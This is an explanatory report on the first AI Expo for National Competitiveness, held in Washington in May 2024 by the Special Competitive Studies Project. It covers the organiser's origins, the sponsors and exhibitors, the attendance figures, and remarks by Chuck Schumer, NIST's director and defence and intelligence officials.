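# The First AI+ Expo for National Competitiveness, Washington, May 2024

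## Why SCSP launched the expo and how it was set up

The AI Expo for National Competitiveness was a free trade show and conference on artificial intelligence, held at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center in Washington, D.C., on 7 and 8 May 2024. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that recommends ways for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and related technologies, organised it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chairs SCSP. Technology companies, defence contractors, federal agencies and universities had booths in one hall, and officials and executives spoke on stages in the same building. A second expo followed in 2025, when SCSP (2025) began to advertise the event as the "AI+ Expo".

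### From a congressional commission to a private foundation

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari, a former chief of staff to the White House national security adviser, ran it day to day as executive director. The commission finished its work in 2021, and Schmidt launched SCSP as its successor that October (SCSP, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project*, 2021). He became its chair and Bajraktari its chief executive. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who had led the NSCAI alongside Schmidt, joined the board.

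Bajraktari told senators in 2023, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, that SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the NSCAI. This was fair, since he also asked Congress for $32 billion for non-defence AI research and for a national pool of computing power for researchers, both of which the NSCAI had already recommended. Legally, however, the NSCAI was a public commission that answered to Congress, while SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund.

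The founders also had an older model in mind, the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956. Henry Kissinger led the project's group of prominent thinkers, who tried to work out what the United States should do about the Cold War. SCSP's name echoes that project's, and according to Bajraktari, Kissinger urged him and Schmidt to set up SCSP.

SCSP describes itself as "non-partisan" in most of its press releases and "bipartisan" in some other documents. Its board has ties to both parties. Michèle Flournoy was under secretary of defence for policy in the Obama administration, Nadia Schadlow was a deputy national security adviser under Donald Trump, and Mac Thornberry is a former Republican congressman who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP urges the government to use more new technology in defence, and its chair has had ties to companies that could supply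 it. On a disclosure form for the House of Representatives, Schmidt (2023) reported "numerous investments" and posts as director, officer or adviser at a range of companies, including Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military. The form is not evidence that these ties influence SCSP's advice, but they are relevant context for it.

### Project Maven

Speakers at the expo repeatedly brought up Google's involvement in Project Maven, which predated SCSP. The Pentagon started the project in April 2017, when Work was deputy secretary, to pick out objects in drone footage using machine learning. Human analysts had until then done this by eye. Google supplied some of the technology, but in 2018 thousands of its employees protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. At the time, Schmidt advised Google's parent company and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel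 of outsiders that counsels the Pentagon. In defence circles the withdrawal became the standard example of Silicon Valley refusing to work with the military. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became one of Maven's main contractors. Palantir and Google both sponsored the expo.

### What SCSP wanted from a trade show

When SCSP opened registration, it gave its reasons for the expo in *Major Expo on National AI Competitiveness Addresses America’s Readiness to Lead*. Bajraktari wanted the United States "positioned to win the techno-economic competition in AI" by 2030. By this SCSP mainly means the contest with China over who develops, builds and profits from the technology. SCSP still calls the years to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future". Bajraktari also spoke of a "vital need for a national public-private partnership", which was to produce a roadmap for American leadership.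 The remaining aim was to educate the public about AI. Bajraktari did not say how winning would be measured, so it is hard to judge the expo against its largest goal.

SCSP (2024) gave its fullest explanation of how the expo would help government and industry work together in an information packet for prospective exhibitors and sponsors, which listed the groups it hoped to attract and what each would gain. Federal agencies could show their own technology, learn what companies had to offer and find partners. Allied governments could set up joint research. Startups would meet investors, and students would meet people who ran technology companies. SCSP was therefore relying largely on introductions to build the partnership, with buyers, sellers and funders in one room for two days. Entry was free to draw the public.

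The packet was also a sales brochure. SCSP invited companies to "build brand awareness and thought leadership" and to "shape the conversation on national competitiveness" before an audience including government representatives and potential investors. This fits a little awkwardly with public education, because visitors would learn about the technology largely from the firms that sell it. SCSP seems to have become more careful about this later. Its terms for the 2026 event, *Sponsorship Levels & Benefits* (2025), required sponsors' demonstrations and talks to relate to the event's "charitable purposes" and barred sponsors from using them to solicit sales or advertise products. The 2024 packet has no such condition, though individual contracts may have had one.

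The expo differed from SCSP's earlier gatherings in having an exhibition floor, where SCSP initially expected about 200 exhibitors, and free admission for the public. The earlier gatherings were the Global Emerging Technology Summits of 2022 and 2023 and the first Ash Carter Exchange, a defence forum, in May 2023. SCSP advertised them by naming their speakers. In its invitation to the expo, SCSP recalled that the 2023 summit had featured Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Pat Gelsinger of Intel, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and ministers from Japan and Ukraine. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and five other senators also spoke at that summit. For the first Exchange, SCSP listed the former defence secretaries Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and General Mark Milley, among others. SCSP promised a similar line-up of speakers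 for 2024.

### An open hall and a closed forum

Events DC's *AI Expo for National Competitiveness*, the venue operator's listing, described the expo as "free and open to the public". SCSP's floor plan had a centre stage, several smaller stages for demonstrations and a studio for live podcasts. Around these were breakout rooms, which SCSP offered to outside organisations for side events on an agreed topic. Its notional list of possible partners gives an idea of whom it hoped to attract. The list included Nvidia, the Council on Foreign Relations, and British and Australian research institutes that work on defence. By mid-April SCSP was announcing more than 35 special events.

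The second Ash Carter Exchange, an invitation-only forum, ran in the same building on the same two days. It was named after Ash Carter, who was defence secretary from 2015 to 2017 and had brought Schmidt onto the Defense Innovation Board. His widow, Stephanie Carter, hosted the forum with SCSP. SCSP intended the Exchange for ideas on how to connect innovation with national security, and the expo for demonstrating technologies of "strategic significance for the United States and the free world".

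*Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security Convenes Prominent Public-Sector Leaders* (2024), which SCSP published in March, lists nineteen confirmed speakers. Fifteen of them held posts in the government or the armed forces at the time, including General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two under secretaries of defence and the heads of four federal agencies that fund advanced research. Of the other four, Flournoy and Schadlow sit on SCSP's board. None of the nineteen was there as a company executive. Companies had the expo floor, which was open to anyone, but members of the public needed an invitation to hear the Pentagon's buyers and research chiefs at the Exchange.

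### Who paid, and for what

The expo had no ticket income, so its funding had to come from exhibitors, sponsors and SCSP itself. Exhibitors paid $35 a square foot, or $3,500 for the smallest standard booth. Sponsors chose from four tiers in the packet: Trailblazer at $250,000, Innovator at $100,000, Disruptor at $50,000 and Maverick at $25,000. SCSP also offered custom arrangements above the top tier.

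Floor space was a small part of what sponsors bought. At SCSP's own prices, a Trailblazer's booth was worth $22,000, less than a tenth of the fee, and a Maverick's was worth $3,500. The rest of the fee paid for publicity, invitations to VIP events, time on a demonstration stage and a speaking slot, which every tier included. Mavericks and Disruptors got a place on a panel, while a Trailblazer could have a keynote. Some executives may therefore have spoken at the expo because their employer's package included a slot. For 2026, SCSP raised the top two prices to $300,000 and $125,000, kept the lower two the same and replaced the Mavericks' panel seat with an hour in a side room.

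SCSP made its sponsors public in batches between February and May.

| Announced in 2024 | Sponsor | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Palantir | Lead sponsor |
| 28 February | Datenna | Disruptor |
| 28 February | Groq, Lockheed Martin | Maverick |
| 27 March | NobleReach Foundation, With Honor Action, a South Dakota delegation | Maverick |
| 4 April | Rhombus Power | Innovator |
| 4 April | Skydio | Disruptor |
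| 4 April | Stairwell, Strider Technologies, Booz Allen Hamilton | Maverick |
| 18 April | Microsoft, Google | Innovator+ |
| 1 May | Qualcomm, Amazon Web Services, GE Aerospace | Disruptor |
| 1 May | Altana, Credo AI, DC Startup Week, Deloitte, Exiger, JBG Smith, MITRE, ST Engineering | Maverick |

Palantir was the first sponsor and the lead one. When SCSP (2024) announced its sponsorship, Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said that such forums were key to the "ecosystem needed to maintain our national security and competitive edge". Several of the later sponsors had a direct commercial interest in rivalry with China. SCSP's *Datenna, Groq, and Lockheed Martin Join Roster of Sponsors* (2024) introduced Datenna, which sells governments intelligence on Chinese technology and industry. SCSP's *Rhombus Power, Skydio, Stairwell, Strider Technologies, and Booz Allen Hamilton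 Join* (2024) added Strider, which helps organisations detect intellectual-property theft directed by foreign states; Skydio, an American drone maker; and Rhombus Power, which builds decision software for defence agencies. Rhombus Power's chief executive, Anshuman Roy, spoke of an arena "in which second place is simply not an option".

Others had less obvious reasons to be there. The group that SCSP (2024) announced in March included a nonprofit that wants to reduce polarisation in Congress by backing veterans, and the state of South Dakota, which wanted to attract cybersecurity businesses. The largest technology companies joined late. SCSP's *Microsoft and Google Join as Sponsors for First AI Expo* (2024) appeared less than three weeks before the expo opened and listed both companies at "Innovator+", a level that was not in the packet.

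SCSP's *Eleven Additional Sponsors Join for First-Ever AI Expo for National Competitiveness* (2024) announced the final eleven sponsors, including the only ones that put much stress on caution. Navrina Singh, chief executive of Credo AI, which sells tools for governing the use of AI, called for adoption "with speed and safety in equal measure, not speed alone". Charles Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, said that public trust was essential and that the United States should lead in AI assurance, the work of checking that systems do what they should. Both organisations were in the cheapest sponsorship tier.

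The table lists 25 sponsors, if the South Dakota delegation counts as one. SCSP later gave the total as 29, so a few must have joined another way. At list prices, the 22 sponsors in the packet's ordinary tiers would have paid $750,000. If Microsoft and Google each paid at least the Innovator rate, and Palantir at least the Trailblazer rate, the total comes to about $1.2 million. These figures are estimates, and the companies may have paid quite different amounts.

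### The strategy document

On the expo's opening day, The Washington Times (2024) reported that SCSP would follow the event with a "strategic vision" for American leadership in innovation. SCSP published it later that month as *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024). The expo probably had little influence on the text. SCSP presented the document as the culmination of its work since its founding, and the newspaper had already quoted lines from an early May SCSP newsletter that reappear in the document almost word for word.

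SCSP modelled the paper on NSC-68, a secret 1950 report that argued for a military build-up and the worldwide containment of the Soviet Union. In SCSP's paper, the adversary is an "Axis of Disruptors" made up of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. SCSP concedes that the four distrust one another and have no formal alliance, and that China has a shrinking population and a property crisis. But it still calls the competition "existential" and holds that success between 2025 and 2030 is critical. SCSP is also impatient with caution in foreign policy, writing that "the constant red-teaming of risks of escalation is counterproductive". Red-teaming means deliberately searching for ways a plan could go wrong.

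The proposals cover innovation, security and the economy. The most concrete is a set of national "moonshot" programmes. SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness* lists these as artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), biotechnology, advanced networks, computing power, energy and advanced manufacturing. SCSP also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt new technology faster, closer trade with allies, and a revival of American factories. It warned that a developer cannot withdraw an AI model that anyone can download once it turns out to be dangerous, but also that heavy regulation would give rivals an advantage.

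*Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared SCSP's paper with "Situational Awareness", a widely read essay on the race to advanced AI that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Because SCSP's paper came out first, the post concluded that fairly mainstream discussion of technology and national security in Washington had already been moving in Aschenbrenner's direction.

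## Who exhibited and how many people came

SCSP had hoped for 200 or more exhibitors and got about 150. *Exhibitors from the 2024 AI Expo*, an alphabetical list that SCSP put online before the second expo, has 154 lines, but four organisations take up two lines each, which leaves 150 exhibitors. Percipient.ai has two identical entries, Palantir has an extra one for its recruiters, the Digital Chamber (a trade association) is listed under two names, and a stray line break splits SparkCognition Government Systems into two entries.

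SCSP did not group the exhibitors. Sorting them by hand gives this breakdown:

| Kind of exhibitor | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services, defence and intelligence agencies | 15 | US Army, Defense Innovation Unit, National Reconnaissance Office |
| Energy Department laboratories | 13 | Argonne, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos |
| Other federal agencies and programmes | 18 | National Science Foundation, NOAA, Internal Revenue Service |
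| Large technology companies | 4 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm |
| Established defence contractors | 5 | Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton, GE Aerospace, ST Engineering |
| Start-ups and other companies | 69 | Skydio, Groq, Helion Energy |
| Universities and their institutes | 14 | Virginia Tech, Georgetown, Dakota State |
| Nonprofits, trade associations and others | 12 | Red Cross, MITRE, Fusion Industry Association |

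Some of these classifications are debatable. Palantir could go with the large technology companies, and several of the start-ups, such as Rebellion Defense and Skydio, could count as defence firms. The start-up row also includes some exhibitors that don't fit well there, including the carmaker Lucid Motors, *Foreign Policy* magazine and a law firm.

Federal bodies made up nearly a third of the list. Some had an obvious connection with the theme of competing with China, like the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The connection was less clear for the Copyright Office and the Internal Revenue Service. The Army, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force each had an entry, but the Navy had none.

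Some exhibitors were probably there to recruit. The Air Force's civilian hiring service had a stand, and so did ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with security clearances. NewsUSA's promotional article *AI Expo Convenes and Educates* (2024) describes a "Talent Marketplace" where visitors could ask about jobs and university courses. A bookstore displayed more than 100 titles and hosted conversations with some of their authors.

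Many of the companies were not AI companies in the narrow sense. Three fusion-power firms came, along with their trade association. Venus Aerospace works on hypersonic flight, and Vulcan Elements makes rare-earth magnets, for which the United States depends heavily on China. This fit SCSP's broad idea of national competitiveness. Safety had a smaller presence. Credo AI had a stand, and the Discovery Partners Institute, part of the University of Illinois system, used *Attend the AI Expo for National Competitiveness* to advertise a poster on the safety of language models and a live demonstration.

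The Washington Times reported in April that SCSP had also promised representatives of "partner and allied countries". Several foreign companies exhibited, but the only foreign government agency on the exhibitor list is Business France, which promotes French exports and investment in France. Allied officials may have preferred speaking on stage and attending the Ash Carter Exchange to running a booth.

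OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia sent speakers but are not on the exhibitor list. The list is incomplete, because it also omits the National Security Agency (NSA), which had its "own small booth" according to Poulson (2024), *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China*. Of the 25 sponsors that SCSP announced before the event, 18 appear by name. Amazon Web Services and Deloitte are among those missing. Every standard sponsorship package included a booth, so either these companies did not use theirs or SCSP left them off the list.

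Poulson reports that an executive at Google Public Sector, Google's government business, called the expo the largest concentration of American technology companies ever in Washington. The number of companies makes this plausible, but most were small, and several of the largest firms in AI had no listed stand.

### Palantir's booth

Palantir, the lead sponsor, exhibited in the centre of the hall under a large sign reading "To Empower Warfighters". *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (The Wire China, 2024) describes a former submarine officer demonstrating Gaia, the company's mapping platform. The screen showed a crisis in the waters around Kinmen, a plausible starting point for a conflict over Taiwan. Taiwan governs the island, which lies only a few kilometres from the Chinese mainland.

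In the demonstration, a user could nominate targets from the map, which means proposing them for attack, usually for someone more senior to approve. The user could also mark civilian sites and have a language model summarise them. Showing both targets and civilian sites on one map should make it easier to keep an attack away from a hospital. But a shelter that nobody has marked will not appear, and the model's summary can leave out something important.

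Palantir also showed software that pairs weapons with targets. Such a system ranks the possible combinations of available weapons and targets by some measure, for example how quickly or reliably each weapon could hit. If the measure leaves out harm to civilians, the software may rank a more destructive option first, and the operator has to notice the problem. Poulson writes that when someone asked the manager giving the demonstration how the system took civilian harm into account, the manager took the software off the screen.

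The manager may not have been free to discuss civilian harm, so the software may still take civilians into account. Other Palantir employees gave talks on "Civilian Harm Mitigation" on both days of the expo, but the company was less forthcoming about how one of its targeting products dealt with the subject, which a visitor would need to know to judge the product.

Primer, a smaller company that works with Palantir, presented an intelligence product called Delta. Delta's summary of the war in Gaza included a hearing at the International Court of Justice on allegations that Israel was committing genocide. Poulson contrasted this with Google's chatbot Gemini, which listed reported human rights violations by China but suggested a web search when he asked the same question about Israel.

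### The Energy Department pavilion

The Energy Department ran its own programme at booth 213, where the national laboratories mostly showed research. The pavilion's agenda, which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility published, listed 16 talks, 11 demonstration slots, two virtual-reality exhibits and two panels. All thirteen laboratories on SCSP's list gave at least one talk. The subjects included offshore wind, nuclear energy, biosecurity and particle physics.

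Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, demonstrated HydraGNN, a tool for discovering and designing materials. It uses graph neural networks, AI models for data made up of points and the links between them. For a material, the points can be atoms and the links can be the connections between neighbouring atoms. After training on materials with known properties, such a model can predict the properties of new ones, so researchers can spend laboratory time on the most promising. HydraGNN can learn several properties at once and spread the work over many processors, which helps when there are very many candidates to check.

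Oak Ridge's other demonstration, INTERSECT, connects AI, computer simulations and scientific instruments so that results from one can guide the next step in another. Ben Mintz, who directs the initiative, presented it as a way to build "smart labs of the future", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Inaugural AI Expo for National Competitiveness gives ORNL platform*. Lawrence Livermore exhibited a related system for developing "self-driving" laboratories and gave it more time than any other demonstration on the agenda, with four hours on the first day and three on the second.

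Argonne National Laboratory's *AI Expo features groundbreaking technologies* (2024) lists the laboratory's two demonstrations, both given by Valerie Taylor and Venkat Vishwanath. One used large language models to study how proteins interact. Scientists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a model designed for text can learn patterns in those strings too. The other applied AI to quantum many-body physics, the study of large numbers of interacting particles. Exact calculations quickly become impossible as the number of particles grows, so good approximations are valuable.

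Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) apparently drew one of the larger crowds. Robert Rallo demonstrated PermitAI, which uses generative AI to help with environmental reviews and permits. Federal agencies often have to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, and the paperwork can run to many hundreds of pages. PermitAI is meant to improve the "outcomes and efficiency" of permitting, according to PNNL's event page, *AI Expo 24* (2024). Mitchell-Jones, who works for the laboratory, reported in *PNNL Showcases AI Innovations at National Competitiveness Expo* (2024) that the session was standing room only. Permitting affects competitiveness fairly directly because power lines and factories need permits, but faster paperwork is only an improvement if the reviews remain accurate.

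Elsewhere in the pavilion, Sandia invited visitors to "try to fool" an anomaly-detection system and to interact with language models in a virtual-reality exhibit. Idaho National Laboratory showed a digital twin of a nuclear reactor, a computer model that runs alongside the real machine. It was meant to detect signs of nuclear proliferation as they happened.

The Energy Department also used the expo to announce an initiative called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, which was to build AI systems with the supercomputers, data and scientists of all 17 national laboratories. Mitchell-Jones reports that the department's deputy secretary, David Turk, and its under secretary for science, Geri Richmond, visited the pavilion, and that PNNL's staff told visitors about job openings.

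### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect civilians and prisoners in war, was one of the few exhibitors that were not selling or recruiting. Its exhibit was a mock shelter, unusual in a hall where other stands advertised targeting software. The organisation stays publicly neutral so that warring parties will let it work in conflict zones, which limited what its staff could say about other participants. They declined to respond directly when Poulson asked about main-stage speakers' remarks on civilian deaths.

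The ICRC came back in 2025 with a booth about the dangers of AI in armed conflict. Jonathan Horowitz, one of its legal advisers, told Combs (2025, *Red Cross booth at AI defence conference offers stark reminder*) that the rules of war already apply to new technology and that the ICRC wanted to remind people what they were. Its main concern was that humans keep control when armed forces use AI to help make decisions. But Horowitz said AI could also give armed forces a better idea of where hospitals are, and "with that knowledge militaries should know not to attack those locations".

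That is close to the argument for marking civilian sites in a tool like Gaia. The ICRC's condition is that people with the knowledge act on it, and a trade show demonstration cannot establish that they will.

### The attendance figures

SCSP gave out several sets of figures before and after the expo, and others repeated or altered them.

| Date | Source | Visitors | Exhibitors | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
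| January 2024 | SCSP release | not given | 200-plus expected | not given |
| Undated, before the expo | SCSP invitation | about 7,000 expected | about 200 expected | not given |
| 18 April | SCSP release | more than 6,500 expected | over 150 expected | more than 250 expected |
| 7 May | The Washington Times | more than 11,000 registered | more than 150 | "hundreds" |
| 30 May | Mitchell-Jones | 10,000 | not given | not given |
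| June | NewsUSA | over 10,000 | 150 | 440 |

The exhibitor figures are the easiest to check, and the final figure of about 150 matches the published list. The forecast fell from 200 to about 150 during the spring. There was a small discrepancy in April, when a trade website's version of SCSP's sponsorship announcement, *Microsoft, Google Join as Sponsors for First-Ever AI Expo for National Competitiveness* (2024), gave "over 160". Booths were still available on 18 April, but by 1 May SCSP had sold out the floor and started a waiting list. Perhaps exhibitors took larger spaces than SCSP had planned for.

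Visitor numbers are much less certain. The 11,000 on opening day were people who had registered, and because registration was free, they lost no money if they didn't come. Oak Ridge National Laboratory nevertheless described "more than 11,000 attendees". SCSP's June total of 10,000 would imply a turnout of about 90 per cent, which would be remarkable for a free event. However, people may have kept registering after the doors opened, and the June total also covers the Ash Carter Exchange. SCSP has not explained how it counted, so the 10,000 is best treated as the organiser's claim. Attendance could have been well below that figure and still met the original target of 7,000.

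The June figure of 440 speakers also includes the Exchange, so it is not directly comparable with the 250 that SCSP promised in April. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported over 350 presenters. SCSP (2025) later gave the totals as 156 exhibitors, over 400 speakers and more than 10,000 attendees from 84 countries.

The 2025 and 2026 expos lasted three days and were larger, but their figures are also inconsistent. For 2025, SCSP (2026) claimed more than 15,000 attendees, over 500 speakers and 176 exhibitors, but another SCSP release gave 156 exhibitors, the same number as for 2024. Both releases also repeated the previous year's figure of 84 countries, so SCSP may have copied some of the old text without updating it. Mitchell-Jones (2025), in *PNNL Demonstrates AI Innovations at National Competitiveness Expo*, put attendance at more than 25,000. The Wire China reported only "thousands", but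 its reporters found the event "bigger, burlier and buzzier", with robot dogs in the hall and servicemen racing drones. For May 2026, PNNL (2026) gave an estimated 20,000 attendees, 400 speakers and 175 exhibitors. The next expo, in May 2027, is due to return to two days, and SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* promises exhibitors more than 18,000 "registered attendees". A ten-by-ten-foot booth, which cost $3,500 in 2024, now starts at $5,500.

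## What government officials and AI companies said on stage

Chuck Schumer was scheduled to speak on the first day of the expo, but a fire emergency forced people to leave before his session. He came back at 10 a.m. the next day, 8 May, and joked that his speech had been so hot that it "almost set the house on fire". Neither he nor Bajraktari, who introduced him, explained the cause of the emergency. After opening remarks, he took questions from Tammy Haddad, who hosts a podcast on AI policy. Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad* (2024) has a full transcript.

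### Schumer's plan for Congress

Schumer told the audience that "innovation must be our North Star". He used the word in two senses. "Transformational" innovation meant the benefits he hoped for, such as curing cancer, ending world hunger and defending the country. "Sustainable" innovation meant finding guardrails to protect jobs and civil rights while the technology developed. Calling both innovation makes them sound easier to reconcile than they may be. He said guardrails "cannot stand in the way of innovation", and he gave no example of a rule worth having even if it slowed companies down.

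His case for guardrails was largely that the industry needs them. People will not use AI they distrust, he said, and if the public came to see it as unfair or dangerous, "the whole enterprise could be squashed". He also worried that without rules, companies that cut corners would gain an advantage.

The plan he described came from a working group of four senators: Schumer, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In autumn 2023 they had held nine "insight forums", each with about 20 guests who talked to one another instead of reading statements. Elon Musk, for example, sat down with Liz Shuler, president of the country's largest union federation. The group would publish a roadmap, and the Senate's committees would turn it into separate bills. "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan," Schumer said.

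Schumer said elections would come first. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the committee responsible for them, was "almost ready to go" with rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. The presidential election was six months away, and Schumer feared that voters would stop believing in the result. He said the commerce and homeland security committees were also well along, while those for health, housing and education were further behind.

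Because the work went committee by committee, a dispute over liability, for example, could not hold up a bill on deepfakes. But each bill would need its own majority in an election year. Schumer hoped that some would pass by the end of the year, but "not everything, maybe not most", according to FedScoop's *Schumer says AI roadmap coming soon from Senate working group*.

He modelled his approach on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories and scientific research. He said that law began when Young suggested it to him while they were both on exercise bikes in the Senate gym. It was an encouraging precedent for a bipartisan bill that spends money, but less so for one that regulates an industry.

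Schumer argued that the United States would fall behind China if Congress did nothing. He said, without giving figures, that China was spending "much more money" on science and AI. This is plausible only if he meant government money, since American companies were investing far more in AI than Chinese ones. He wanted to work with almost every other country, including India, and hoped that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would help pay for computing.

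Haddad asked whether Congress could protect workers. Schumer replied that globalisation was the model to avoid, because it had made the world richer while "no one paid attention to the people who would pay a price". He told a story from one of the forums about a Las Vegas hotel company that had used AI to plan its cleaners' rounds. The software sent someone from the 23rd floor of one tower to another tower half a mile away with ten minutes to get there. The company fixed the schedule only after talking to the cleaners.

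Haddad also suggested that there was too much talk of doomsday. Schumer disagreed, because "to not talk about it, the fears get worse". He compared the subject to UFOs, and he had a bill to make the government disclose more of what it knew about them. He mentioned the view that even a 10 per cent chance of AI helping to create a virus that wiped out humanity would be reason enough to stop, but he left open what Congress should do about it. His argument was mostly about calming the public, and it would apply equally if the danger were imaginary.

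### The Senate roadmap

The working group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May, a week after the interview. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, set out its recommendations, which match what Schumer had said fairly closely:

| Subject | Schumer at the expo | The roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $32 billion of public money | Fund research across federal agencies, a national pool of computing power, and testing of AI systems |
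| Elections | Pass rules on deepfakes soon | Encourage watermarks and other ways to trace content; help local election offices pay for preparations |
| Work | Give unions a seat at the table | Write laws on retraining; study how AI may displace workers |
| China | Outcompete it and work with other countries | Decide when to restrict exports of powerful AI; consider banning social scoring |
| Extreme risks | Discuss them openly | Define artificial general intelligence and assess how likely and how dangerous it is |

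The senators were most definite about spending. On regulation, they mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" ideas, and they listed artificial general intelligence for further study. Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, described them as putting off regulation while urging the government to spend billions. The criticism is reasonable, although Schumer had never promised finished rules, and four senators could not have written them without the committees.

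SCSP's leaders had reason to be pleased, because the $32 billion was the amount Bajraktari had asked Congress for in 2023. Schmidt had also taken part in the forums, and Miller and colleagues note that he was one of only two people the senators invited to more than one. It is hard to say how much this affected the outcome, because many others were also asking for research money.

Congress passed neither a broad AI law nor Klobuchar's election bills before its term ended in January 2025. Republicans then took control of the Senate, and Schumer was no longer majority leader. A narrower idea from the roadmap became law in May 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

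### The Commerce Department

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke on the first day. No text of her remarks appears to have been published. The evidence that she appeared comes from NewsUSA's promotional article and from the next speaker, Laurie Locascio, who began by saying that Raimondo had just been on the stage. Locascio directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Her prepared text is in NIST's *SCSP AI Expo for National Competitiveness*, though she may have departed from it.

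Locascio argued that standards help a country compete because they create trust. "If we don't have trust in a new technology, we won't use it," her text reads. Her example was online shopping. Customers type in their credit card numbers because encryption stops thieves from reading them on the way to the shop, and NIST wrote standards for that encryption. By 2023, Americans were spending over $1 trillion a year online. Standards also help manufacturers, since a carmaker that can specify a part exactly can buy it from several suppliers and is less exposed if one fails.

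AI is a harder case than encryption because engineers can state fairly precisely what an encryption method has to do, but in 2024 there was no agreed way to measure whether a language model was safe. Much of the work Locascio described was an attempt to develop such measurements. In the week before the expo, NIST had published four drafts for comment. Two were about managing the risks of generative AI, one was about making it clear when AI had produced or altered content, and one was a plan for international standards. NIST had also started a series of challenges to find better ways to tell human content from AI content.

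NIST was also setting up the US AI Safety Institute to test models and write safety guidelines. More than 200 companies, research groups and other organisations had joined a consortium to help it. Locascio presented this work as part of competitiveness, so she and Schumer agreed that it would help American AI to spread. Neither said much about what should happen if a valuable model failed a safety test.

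The Trump administration later took "safety" out of the institute's name. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to give the institute a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

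Locascio spent much of her speech on chips, without which, she said, American leadership in AI would be "nothing". NIST was running the $50 billion programme created by the CHIPS and Science Act, and the government had reached preliminary agreements with seven companies for more than $29 billion in direct funding. The sums she mentioned for AI itself were far smaller. The new institute she announced for AI in manufacturing, for example, would get up to $70 million over five years.

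### Defence and intelligence officials

On a panel on 8 May, Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said of the old dispute between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, "I think that debate's over," according to Poulson. Mulchandani had worked in Silicon Valley before joining the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019. In his view, the dispute had started with Project Maven, and the wars in Ukraine and Israel had helped to end it. He thought most of Silicon Valley saw technology, national defence and "economic defense" as "all now one thing".

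Margaret Palmieri, the deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, sat next to him. Poulson does not quote her, so it is unclear whether she agreed. Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's research director, and David van Weel, who led NATO's programmes for new technology, joined the panel remotely.

Much in the hall supported Mulchandani, including Google's sponsorship of an event full of defence agencies. But he was describing companies, and the protests over Maven had come from their employees. Google's management was clearly willing to do such work, though some of its staff still objected. Poulson points out that in the month before the expo, Google had fired more than 50 workers who protested against Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel, worth about $1.2 billion.

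About an hour later, on the same stage, Michèle Flournoy said, "We are way past the Snowden moment." She was referring to Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor whose 2013 leaks about the agency's mass surveillance badly damaged its relations with technology companies. As a former Pentagon official and a co-founder of the consultancy WestExec Advisors, Flournoy knew both sides well, but her background also gave her an interest in their getting along.

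General Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke at the Ash Carter Exchange rather than on the expo's open stages. Clark's Defense Department news story, *Brown: Joint Force Must Maintain Current Edge*, gives the Exchange as the venue, and a photo caption in a reprint, *Force Must Maintain Current Edge, Prepare for Emerging Threats* (2024), gives the date as 7 May. Brown said that all five threats in the national defence strategy (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and violent extremists) were active and that some were working together. He said, "I don't play for second place," and wanted the armed forces to deal with current threats while preparing for later ones.

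He was more restrained about AI. A year earlier, he said, presentations at the Pentagon seemed to feature AI "as if it was going to solve our problems". Defense One's *There’s ‘still more work to be done’ for DOD on AI* (2024) reports that his example of real progress was a system that uses language models to sort through recruits' medical records and flag items for staff to check. Palantir's booth featured targeting software, but his example suggests that some of the military's early gains from language models were in paperwork.

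Michael Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, saw "tremendous opportunity" in AI for research, but said that analysts had to understand how an algorithm reached its results before they used it to advise policymakers. He said it would be "a challenge" once tools began to find patterns and make predictions on a basis that nobody understood. Many modern AI systems already do this, so his condition would rule them out unless agencies accepted thorough testing in place of understanding.

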